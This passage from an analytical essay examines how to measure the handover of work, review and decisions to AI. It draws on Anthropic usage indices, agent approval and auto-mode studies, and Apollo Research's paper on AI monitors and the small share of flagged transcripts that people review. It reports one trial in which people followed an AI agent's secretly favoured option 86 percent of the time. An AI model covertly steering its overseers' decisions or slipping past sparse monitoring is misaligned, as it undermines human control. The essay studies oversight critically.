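The two figures for the first sample probably differ because of the conversations that fit neither group. Dropping them turns 41 percent into about 42, close to the original 43. Another edition, covering February and March 2025, also showed more augmentation than automation. The chat figures for February 2026 come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on Anthropic's report. The trade publication PPC Land also puts augmentation at 53 percent. In the report itself, Anthropic (2026) describes a slight increase in augmentation.

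The choice of classifier affects the results far more than sampling error does. With a million independent conversations, the margin of error on a share of 45 percent is about a tenth of a percentage point. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, labelled the August conversations with a newer Claude model than Anthropic had used for the previous edition. When they relabelled the August sample with the older model, automation came out at 45 percent instead of 49. They still found a significant rise in directive use across many occupations, so some of the increase was probably real. But switching models added four points, as much as automation fell between August and November, when Anthropic changed the classifier again.

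In September, Appel and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that the August rise occurred because the models had become better at getting things right first time, or because users had grown more confident about delegating. In January, they suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, might have led to the November fall by encouraging people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Either explanation could be true, but models and features improve all the time, and the share can rise or fall in response, so its movement is weak evidence of what drives delegation.

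The January report concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation and that the August figure had overstated its speed. That was a fair reading of three data points, but the February figure makes it harder to defend. A new classifier alone can produce a rise as large as the three percentage points seen over thirteen months, so the chat series is best treated as flat.

The API series is shorter and harder to interpret. In August 2025, 77 percent of records were automation, 12 percent were augmentation, and 11 percent were neither. By February, according to Anthropic, automation had "decreased sharply" while augmentation had increased slightly, so the share that was neither must have grown a lot. The most likely reason is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by then produced a large part of the sampled API traffic. It splits a job into many small calls, and a call that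 only opens a file is hard to label as either delegation or collaboration. PPC Land also attributes the fall to the way workflows are classified. If this explanation is right, more work by an agent would have lowered the measured automation share.

The gap between the two products is much larger than any change within either. On the three paths to 2030 that Korinek and colleagues modelled, automation makes up 50, 75 or 90 percent of AI use. Chat, at 44 percent, is below the modest path, while the API was already above the substantial path in August 2025. An analyst could therefore confidently conclude that the handover is slow or fast, depending on which product's figure they took to represent the whole economy.

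### How delegation can grow while the share stays flat

Each sample contains about a million records regardless of how much traffic the product carries, so if work moves from chat to an agent, the move itself does not appear in either share.

Suppose a company's staff do 100 jobs a week with a chatbot, which does 45 of them outright and collaborates with staff on the rest. The company then buys an agent and moves 20 of the jobs to it, 9 that were already automated and 11 that were collaborative. The agent does all 20 by itself. The automated share in chat is still 45 percent (36 of the remaining 80 jobs), but the number of automated jobs across the company has risen from 45 to 56.

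Anthropic reports that coding tasks are moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated workflows in the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent in chat and rose by 14 percent in the API.

This migration doesn't fully explain the chat series. If mostly collaborative work leaves, the automation share of the remaining chats should rise. The arrival of new users should have raised it too. Business Data Solutions reports that people who signed up within the past six months simply handed Claude the task in 38 percent of their chats, compared with 29 percent among longer-standing users. The February sample included many first-time users, some of whom came through Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising. Yet the automation share fell by one percentage point, which Anthropic attributes to small increases in requests for feedback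 and explanations.

The difference between new and experienced users fits poorly with a common account of the handover, in which people start out cautious and delegate more as they learn to trust AI. Anthropic had suggested something similar and now says the data are evidence against it. Experienced users also succeeded more often, by about 3 percentage points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. But the data leave out everyone who stopped using Claude. Experienced users may also have moved the jobs they wanted to delegate into Claude Code, which would make their remaining chats look collaborative.

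The mix of users affects the average automation share in other ways. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation. Women made up 12 percent of that sample. If women became a larger share of users and new users behaved like current ones, the average would fall without anyone delegating less. Growth in countries where few people use Claude would raise the average, because Appel and colleagues found that users there hand over whole tasks more often, even after adjusting for the kind of work.

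The purposes of chats also changed between November and February. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of chats and coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, partly because many students were on holiday. Work stayed at about 45 percent, so more than half of the chats used to calculate the automation share are unrelated to any firm's operations.

Anthropic has also changed its methods between editions. It replaced the classifier, and in March 2026 it moved to a newer version of the occupational codes. In June it replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to group ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, another product for long agentic tasks. Together, these changes make it hard to compare the first edition with the latest, though each may be an improvement.

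Users can delegate larger tasks without changing how their conversations are labelled. A request to translate a paragraph and a request to build and launch an online shop are both labelled directive. If users moved from the first kind of request to the second, the automation share would not change.

### The same model with more freedom

The autonomy scale is meant to capture that difference by measuring how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translation scores low because the text largely determines the answer, while building a website involves many choices. Appel and colleagues introduced the scale in January 2026, along with several other measures. They compared the new classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of chats, and claim only that the classifiers get the direction right.

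In chat, average autonomy barely changed, from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February. The June report found a much larger difference between products. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, and higher for 26 of the 31 types of output. For scripts and snippets of code, the gap was 0.53. Because Cowork is built for longer tasks, the gap between Claude Code and chat alone may be wider.

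People use Claude Code and chat for different things, so part of the gap in autonomy could be a composition effect. In an invented example, 80 percent of chat conversations produce explanations, with an autonomy score of 3.0, and 20 percent produce scripts, with a score of 3.5, for an average of 3.1. The coding agent produces half explanations, which score 3.2, and half scripts, which score 3.9, for an average of 3.55. If chat had the agent's mix of outputs but kept its own scores, its average would be 3.25. The mix therefore accounts for 0.15 of the 0.45 difference, and greater delegation of the same kinds of output accounts for the other 0.30.

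The proportions in Anthropic's data are about the same. About two thirds of the 0.37 comes from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks in Claude Code, and a third from the different mix of tasks. For example, requests for blog posts are similar in both places, but the median chat that produces one takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt.

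Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining Claude Code's higher score. Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, handles 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. However, among conversations that used Sonnet, a cheaper class, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

This counts against the simplest version of the capability-threshold account, in which people delegate as much as the model's reliability allows. On that version, the gap should disappear when the model is the same, and most of it doesn't. (Sonnet has had several releases, so the comparison may not hold the model perfectly fixed.)

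A defender of the account could reply that reliability depends on the whole system. Claude Code can open a project's files, run the program and check whether it works, so the same model may be reliable enough there but not in a chat window. Patel's argument about missing context supports this reply, as does some of the API data. Across tasks, Appel and colleagues found that 1 percent more input came with only 0.38 percent more output. At that rate, an output twice as long needs about six times as much input. They infer that firms may struggle to use AI for complex work when the necessary information is scattered or in people's heads. Software is an exception because most of what the agent needs is already in one place. An accounts department that keeps much of its knowledge in emails and a senior clerk's memory would benefit less from an agent.

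Selection could also produce the gap, if people open Claude Code when they want to hand over a job and a chat when they want to talk it through. The 0.26 would then reflect what they had decided before typing anything, which fits the deliberate-choice account better. A stronger test would follow the same people doing the same jobs before and after they got the agent. The autonomy data rule out a threshold set by the model alone, but without such a test they can't distinguish a threshold for the whole system from a choice about how to work. The data also contain no information about rivals.

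### Who decides, and how well it has to work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks more closely at who decides what in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person makes most of the planning decisions, about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. So even where people give Claude the most freedom, they have delegated much more of the work than of the decisions. If bill payment worked this way, the agent would work out how to match invoices to orders, but people would still decide which suppliers to pay early.

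The study also found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know the subject better, which suggests that the amount of work depends on the user as well as on the model's reliability. Experts may describe the job better. They may also ask for more at once because they can check a long piece of work quickly, which would fit the argument by Catalini and colleagues that checking is the scarce resource. In either case, a firm that dismissed its experienced staff because the agents were doing well might find that the agents then did less, which would slow a handover that had started fast.

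The API records are more direct evidence of reliability. In November 2025, Claude rated its own work successful in 67 percent of chats but only 49 percent of API records, although automation was far more common in the API. At face value, firms are delegating work that fails about half the time, which would favour the competitive account over the threshold account.

But the two success rates measure different things. An API record is a single prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude may mark a useful intermediate step as a failure. In chat, the user can correct a bad first answer before the conversation ends. A firm's software might also run a task three times and keep the one result that passes a test. The records would then show two failures out of three, although those failures cost the firm only a few cents. The 49 percent figure is therefore weak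 evidence that firms tolerate errors, but it is a reason to look at how they filter the output.

How people divide the work depends on the product as well as the task. In August 2025, automation was the more common pattern for 97 percent of tasks in the API but only 47 percent in chat. Many tasks that people do together with Claude in chat are therefore mostly automated in the API. Some of this difference follows from the API's design, since software sends the request and often nobody is there to collaborate.

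Other API findings support the threshold account. Firms use Claude most for tasks such as coding, where the models are strong, even though these tasks cost more to run. After adjusting for the kind of task, Appel and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent fall in cost would raise use by only about 3 percent. They conclude that capability and the value of automating a task matter more than the price of the model. The evidence for capability is indirect because they measured prices, not reliability. It also concerns which tasks firms choose, and competition could still be the reason a firm automates, even if it starts with its easiest tasks.

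### What one provider can see of a firm

For a study of handovers, the most useful record would follow one function at one firm. The closest figures in the index are for office and administrative tasks, which rose from about 10 percent of API records in August 2025 to 13 percent in November. Appel and colleagues read this as a sign that businesses are automating more of their routine back-office work. Two other workflows at least doubled their share of API records between November and February: one finds and contacts potential customers, and the other monitors markets and proposes trades. Both increases are plausible early signs of a handover, but the index doesn't show whether the growth came from many firms or a few.

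An API customer may not be the firm whose work AI is taking over. A software company that sells an invoicing product to 400 businesses can send all of their bills to Claude through one account. If it switches to a cheaper model from another provider, the work of 400 accounts departments disappears from Anthropic's records on the same day, even though AI is still doing that work. The index also omits companies that buy Claude through another company's cloud service, because it covers only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic.

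The records also don't measure how much of a firm's total work is automated, because they cover only what Claude did, not what employees did without it or with another provider's model. Automation could make up nine tenths of a company's Claude use but cover only a hundredth of its work. Comparing records across providers would help only if the providers defined automation in the same way and could identify the same firm in their data.

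Usage records show decisions less clearly than tasks. Managers made up 23 percent of the people in Anthropic's linked survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for other work, and many respondents said AI lacks judgement and management ability. This suggests that managers are not yet passing many of their decisions to Claude. However, a manager who lets an agent choose suppliers may never discuss it in a chat, and the agent's choices would appear in API records as many small purchasing tasks.

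Even a handover that appears in the usage records may look tiny. In November 2025, 0.24 percent of API records were about building and maintaining invoice processing systems. A programmer might generate forty such records while building one system. If the finished system runs on ordinary software, it can then pay a million bills without calling Claude again, so the index would include only the forty records about writing its code.

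## Actions and decisions without human sign-off

The claim that AI works without human sign-off can mean that an agent acted without asking first, that nobody looked at its work afterwards, or that no person made the decision behind it. Reports often count one of these and describe it as another.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices in a month. Clerks approve 400 payments before the money is sent, and the agent makes the other 600 on its own. An auditor later reviews 200 of those 600. The agent therefore made 600 payments without prior approval, but only 400 of those received no human review at all.

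The number of decisions the agent made depends on its instructions. If the finance director told it to pay every matched bill on the due date, it decided very little. If cash ran short and the agent chose which 50 suppliers would wait, it made 50 decisions that a person used to make. The agent would still be making those decisions if a director approved its choices without reading the reasons.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

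Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines in detail how often agents act without approval, using two sets of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, where a tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending an email. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so Claude had to classify each in isolation. The second set comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session, but nearly all of the work is programming.

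During the study period, users had to approve each Claude Code action unless they had changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had reached 750 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as trust that builds up with use, but in chat, long-time users handed over whole tasks less often than new ones. The Claude Code figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent that heavily may have switched off the approval prompts in the first week. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much of the increase comes from a change in who is being counted.

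Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In other cases Claude was slow or stuck, or the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude in about 3 turns out of 100. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections.

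Claude also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35 percent of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation. So people still make some decisions because the agent asks them to. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. If a developer trained its agents to ask less, AI would make more of the decisions at every customer, even if no customer changed its policy.

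### The longest turns

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended purely on the model's capability, each launch should have produced a sharp jump. But a smooth rise is only weak evidence against the capability-threshold account, as with the provider's records in the earlier example.

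A figure that depends on one turn in a thousand is also very sensitive to who uses the product. In an invented example, enthusiasts produce 1 percent of all turns, 5 percent of their turns last more than 45 minutes, and nobody else's do. Only one turn in 2,000 then lasts that long. If enthusiasts grow to 2 percent of turns, it becomes one in 1,000, and the 99.9th percentile reaches 45 minutes although nobody has changed how they work. The reverse may have happened after mid-January, when the number of users doubled and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the mix of users broadened and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

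Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code provides some evidence for the threshold account. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Reliability and independence rose together, as the account predicts. But the data come from one company, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic believes that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle, a deployment gap that it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites a test by the evaluation organisation METR, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile turn lasts about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers measure different things, because METR's is the time a person would need and the other is the time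 Claude ran. A 42-minute turn could contain more than five hours of human work, so the comparison can't show how wide the gap is. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make a similar argument. All three companies sell AI and would benefit if customers used it more freely.

### A person in the loop, apparently

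On the API, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds. When researchers checked Claude's classifications, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was. For example, it might count a customer as involved when an agent moderates a message the customer wrote last week. The estimate can also be too low, because a firm's staff may review the finished work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

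People had some part in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. The overall rate of human involvement can therefore fall without any change in how people supervise a given kind of task. If calls were only of these two kinds and complex ones rose from 30 to 70 percent of the total, involvement would drop from 81 to 73 percent. This drop would still matter to someone worried about losing control, because more of the work would be of the kind that people supervise least.

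Only 0.8 percent of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. An agent might make 100 calls to pay one invoice, most of them to open files and compare numbers, with only the last moving money. In that case, 1 percent of calls would be irreversible even though every job included one. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, partly because it involves long runs of small steps, so these percentages describe programmers' agents better than agents used in accounts or sales.

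### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse a dangerous action when an agent asks for approval. In auto mode, the user no longer has to approve each action. Instead, an AI classifier checks each one and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic published the test in August to support making this mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

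A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

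Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The remaining cells follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it let through. Adding human approval to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. A firm that keeps a person to catch what the AI misses may gain very little.

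The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the earlier argument that shallow review can be rational.

Real users might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had little to lose, or worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated. The catch rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a system that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's announcement gives no false alarm rate for this study. The software developer Willison (2026) responded in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant prompts wear people out and that auto mode is the better solution, but notes that it still missed 11 percent and wants more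 independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

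Approval logs can't replace such a test. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. But most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve most of them. If 10 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a careful user might refuse all 10 and another 20 out of caution, while a careless user might refuse 1 dangerous command and 29 harmless ones. Both would approve 97 percent. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gave an earlier figure of 93 percent, but the difference doesn't show whether people were checking more or less carefully.

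Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval but refuse 3 percent of its commands. A rejected plan may only need a small change, but the difference suggests that programmers still judge what to do while letting most individual steps through. A firm that removed approvals for commands but kept them for plans might lose little effective oversight of its decisions.

### When the vendor changes the default

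On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users had already stopped approving every action. As of June, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Among people using the command-line version, 49.5 percent had written standing permissions for certain commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that pace, all of them would have written such permissions within a year.

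The new default can move the indicator much faster. Suppose a firm's programmers run 100 sessions a week, 30 of them without human approval. After the default changes, they keep the new setting in 50 of the other 70. The share of sessions without human approval rises from 30 to 80 percent in a week, even though no manager has discussed the matter and no programmer trusts AI more than before. An analyst who saw only the chart might conclude that the firm had suddenly handed over its software work to AI.

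The vendor made the deliberate choice here, and its reasons support more than one explanation. It uses the safety tests to argue that auto mode is reliable. Anthropic also reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), though people who chose auto mode early may have been more productive anyway. That figure would appeal to a firm worried about its rivals.

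The staggered timing helps separate the effect of the vendor's choice from that of its customers' choices. Enterprise plans initially kept manual approval as the default, and administrators who had fixed a setting for their staff saw no change. If the share of unapproved sessions rose by 45 points on Team plans in late August and by 5 points on Enterprise plans, the default probably caused most of the 40-point difference. The comparison would have to be quick, because Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise customers within about a month. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

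Changes that customers make themselves are more informative because they are decisions by the firm that can be dated. Garner Health, for example, used its administrator settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A firm's switch back to manual approval would be informative for the same reason.

Auto mode further complicates the count. In the older mode that skips permission checks, no reviewer approves an action before it runs. In auto mode an AI system checks the action first, so the firm has handed over review as well as work. Humans may still review the results later. At Adobe and the vehicle company Nuro, agents in auto mode work through long tasks and engineers review the finished pull requests. A person may therefore read everything that goes into the product even if no human approved any of the individual actions.

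### What "leads" means

Some of the most detailed figures on decisions come from companies that develop AI. In June 2026, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI had automated each one. Others now write these levels as AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
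|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Looks things up or polishes text now and then | Work as before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the choices and join the pieces together |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve the output |
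| AL5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic has applied the scale to its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

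The 26 percent of work at AL4 still has human sign-off, because at that level a person approves the output by definition. Work with little or no human involvement would be AL5, and Anthropic found none. The index does show that people are giving Claude broader instructions and leaving it more of the small decisions along the way.

The rise in the share of work that Claude leads, from under 1 to 26 percent, is also less dramatic if work clusters near a boundary between autonomy levels. Suppose each piece of work has an exact autonomy score, the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and any score above 3.5 counts as "leads". If the average score rose from 2.8 to 3.3, the share that Claude leads would go from about 1 to about 25 percent, so an increase of half a level would look like a 25-fold increase. Another half level would raise the share to 84 percent, so further rapid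 growth in the share would not show that autonomy was rising faster.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. Such records may miss the thinking a researcher does before typing a request, which would make Claude's share of the work look larger than it is. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". If the August raters were more generous than the February ones, some of the rise would come from the raters, just as a new classifier raised the automation share in chat by four points.

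METR's outside assessment of Anthropic gives some support for a cautious reading. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, mainly because AI was helping researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

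### How much people review

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues divide the handover at AI developers into work, review and decisions. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has also tested automatic reviewers made by Anthropic and OpenAI. They think that AI now does nearly all the hands-on work in AI research, that review is following quickly, and that decisions have been handed over least. People still set the broad direction and decide whether to release a model.

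The paper's summary goes further than this evidence by presenting the 26 percent as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. According to the body of the paper, humans still control consequential decisions of this kind, which fits the definition of AL4 better.

An AI monitor checks every action that Anthropic's research and engineering agents take on its most-used internal platform. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Since it flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, the weekly total is between 50 and 100 million. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review between 0.00005 and 0.0001 percent of them. For OpenAI's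 internal coding agents, they put the share escalated for review at between 0.001 and 0.01 percent.

These rates describe dedicated safety review, in which staff look for harmful behaviour. They don't measure how much of the agents' output other employees read. An engineer who examines the code her agent wrote has reviewed it, but the 50 don't include her. So the share of work that no person reviews could be far below 99.9999 percent, and it can't be calculated from either company's figures.

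A low rate of human review can also be adequate if the automatic checks pick out the right cases, as when bank staff look only at the few card payments that seem suspicious. How well the human part of the process works is mostly unknown. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review step, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

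The paper attributes the handover to competitive pressure as well as better technology. It reports that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Even if Claude became infinitely fast, a 100-minute session would still take 80 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. Removing the waiting instead would cut the session to 20 minutes, making it five times faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. As AI gets faster, the work people still do takes up a larger share of the total time, and a company in a race has more reason to drop it.

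The calculation overstates the company's gain, because a researcher can start other sessions while one of them waits. It also doesn't show that competition caused any particular handover, since a monopolist would also want to finish sooner.

### Apollo's proposed measures

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a standard for what AI companies report about review and decisions. Their candidate measures would be useful well beyond AI research.

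| Measure | How a company would obtain it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missed flaws | Plant known faults in agents' work and count those that neither AI monitors nor people catch | Whether review is effective |
| Time to review and fix | Add the time from action to flag, from flag to human review, and from review to remedy | How long an agent can do damage before people stop it |
| Automation level by task | Rate each kind of task from AL0 to AL5 and mark lines of research in which AI leads every task | Full handovers that a company-wide average hides |
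| Resources | Record the computing power that agents may use on experiments without approval | How far agents can pursue their own plans |
| Reserved decisions | List the decisions that only people may authorise, and report any that AI made anyway | Where the company has drawn a line, and whether it holds |
| Overridden proposals | Plant flawed proposals and count how many people reject | Whether people really make the reserved decisions |

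Other fields routinely plant faults to test reviewers. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the inspectors already know. The method probably overstates how well reviewers normally do, since people who suspect a test pay more attention.

The missed-flaw rate could help distinguish the explanations. On the threshold account, a company should hand review to AI once AI misses no more planted flaws than its human reviewers do. On the competitive account, it might do so while AI still misses more, because waiting for people costs too much. The August study of testers fits the threshold account, since auto mode missed 11 percent of dangerous commands and people missed 86 percent. But people did so poorly that AI didn't need to be very reliable to beat them. The threshold also becomes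 easier for AI to meet if a company lets its reviewers grow careless.

Review time matters because agents keep working while people deliberate. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another 2.5 hours. A surge of flags could make the delay much longer. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

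A list of decisions reserved for humans would give outsiders something definite to track. If a firm removed an item, such as the approval of a large training run, that would be a deliberate handover with a known date. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but had not named them by November. Formal approval wouldn't be enough by itself, because an AI could sway the person giving it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured 86 percent of the time. The last row of the table therefore measures for decisions what the tester study measured for commands.

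All of this would describe a few unusual companies, whose staff build the agents, understand them well and work mostly in software, which is easy to test.

### Banks and the missing count

Outside AI development, finance has one of the better records of automated decisions, because banks have automated some decisions for decades and regulators ask about them. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55 percent of the AI uses that firms reported involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous.

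The survey counted uses, regardless of how many decisions each one made. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems and only one, which screens card payments, is fully autonomous. The survey would count 2 percent of the bank's uses as autonomous. But if that system handles a million payments a day while the other 49 together help with 10,000 decisions, AI makes about 99 percent of the decisions without a person. The survey is also old for this purpose. Only 17 percent of the reported uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's agents, which means much of what it measured was older software for tasks such as fraud detection.

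Sisodia argues that how much firms should delegate to AI depends on how serious and reversible a decision is and how well someone can check it independently. In this view, AI could carry out low-stakes actions with strong checks, while a person should keep high-stakes decisions that are hard to verify. If firms follow this advice, unsupervised decisions will spread first where checking is easy. Catalini and colleagues' argument about competition implies otherwise, so a useful count of unsupervised decisions would separate those that are easy to check from those that are hard to check.

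*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) shows what a count of decisions made without human sign-off could look like. It proposes a decision record for payment screening and fills it in with a test dataset. Past audits had found 85 errors in 6,643 cases, which was good enough to let the system approve low-risk payments but not to let it block any. Of 3,267 payments in one period, the system approved 2,777 automatically and sent 490 to people, who also audited 308 cases as a check on the system.

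The system decided 85 percent of the cases without a person. But people reviewed 798 cases, or 24.4 percent, so no one saw about three quarters of them. Of the automatic approvals, 41, or 1.5 percent, were wrong. A single record therefore lists approval, review and error separately. It also shows the system gaining authority over one kind of decision and not another because of evidence about errors, which is how a handover should work according to the capability-threshold account. It does not show whether real fraud departments follow such a procedure.

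In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, Barr (2026) proposes a firm-level "decision automation rate" as part of a broader score for how far a company has adopted AI. The idea is sensible, but the score relies partly on an assessor's judgement, and Barr has not established whether two assessors would agree. Barr applied the index to 14 public companies using their public filings, which rarely state how many decisions software makes. Among ten of them, companies with higher overall scores tended to have larger gains in profit margins. That doesn't validate the decision rate, since margins can grow for many reasons while managers still make every decision.

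No economy-wide count of decisions made without a person appears to exist, for AI or for software in general. One difficulty is agreeing on a unit. A bank makes a decision both when it refuses a card payment and when it chooses a chief executive, but decisions about card payments would dominate a simple total. Counting only a few comparable types of decision, such as paying an invoice, granting a refund or rejecting a job applicant, would be more practical. Firms already log many of these, but they would need to add who or what made the decision, whether a person saw it before it took effect, and how often that person catches mistakes planted as a test.

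Asking firms directly is cheaper, but it measures what managers think they would do, which may differ from what their approval logs would record a year later. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 1,435 German firms one of two scenarios, involving either more or less complex work, and received 1,359 usable answers about human oversight.

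## Surveys and interviews with firms

Most surveys of firms ask whether the firm uses AI at all, which is a simpler question than the one in that German experiment. The US government asks employers this every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025), the results represent every American business with employees except farms.

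Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent two years later. The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, and the share under the new wording was 17.3 percent, according to EIG, an American think tank. It had reached 22 percent by August 2026, a figure cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of large companies.

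A chart that joined the two series would show a rise of seven points in two months, more than the rise over the previous two years. Much of that rise probably comes from the new wording. At most firms, the old question left out AI used in the accounts department. A bakery that makes its bread without AI but whose clerk pastes invoices into a chatbot should have answered no in September and yes in November, although nothing at the bakery had changed.

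Reliably linking the old figures to the new ones would require asking the same firms both questions at the same time. Multiplying the old figures by 1.73, the ratio of 17.3 to 10, would assume that the ratio was the same in 2023, before chatbots had spread through offices, and the same for software companies as for builders. The writer Poleg leaves the break visible in his chart of the survey, which is safer.

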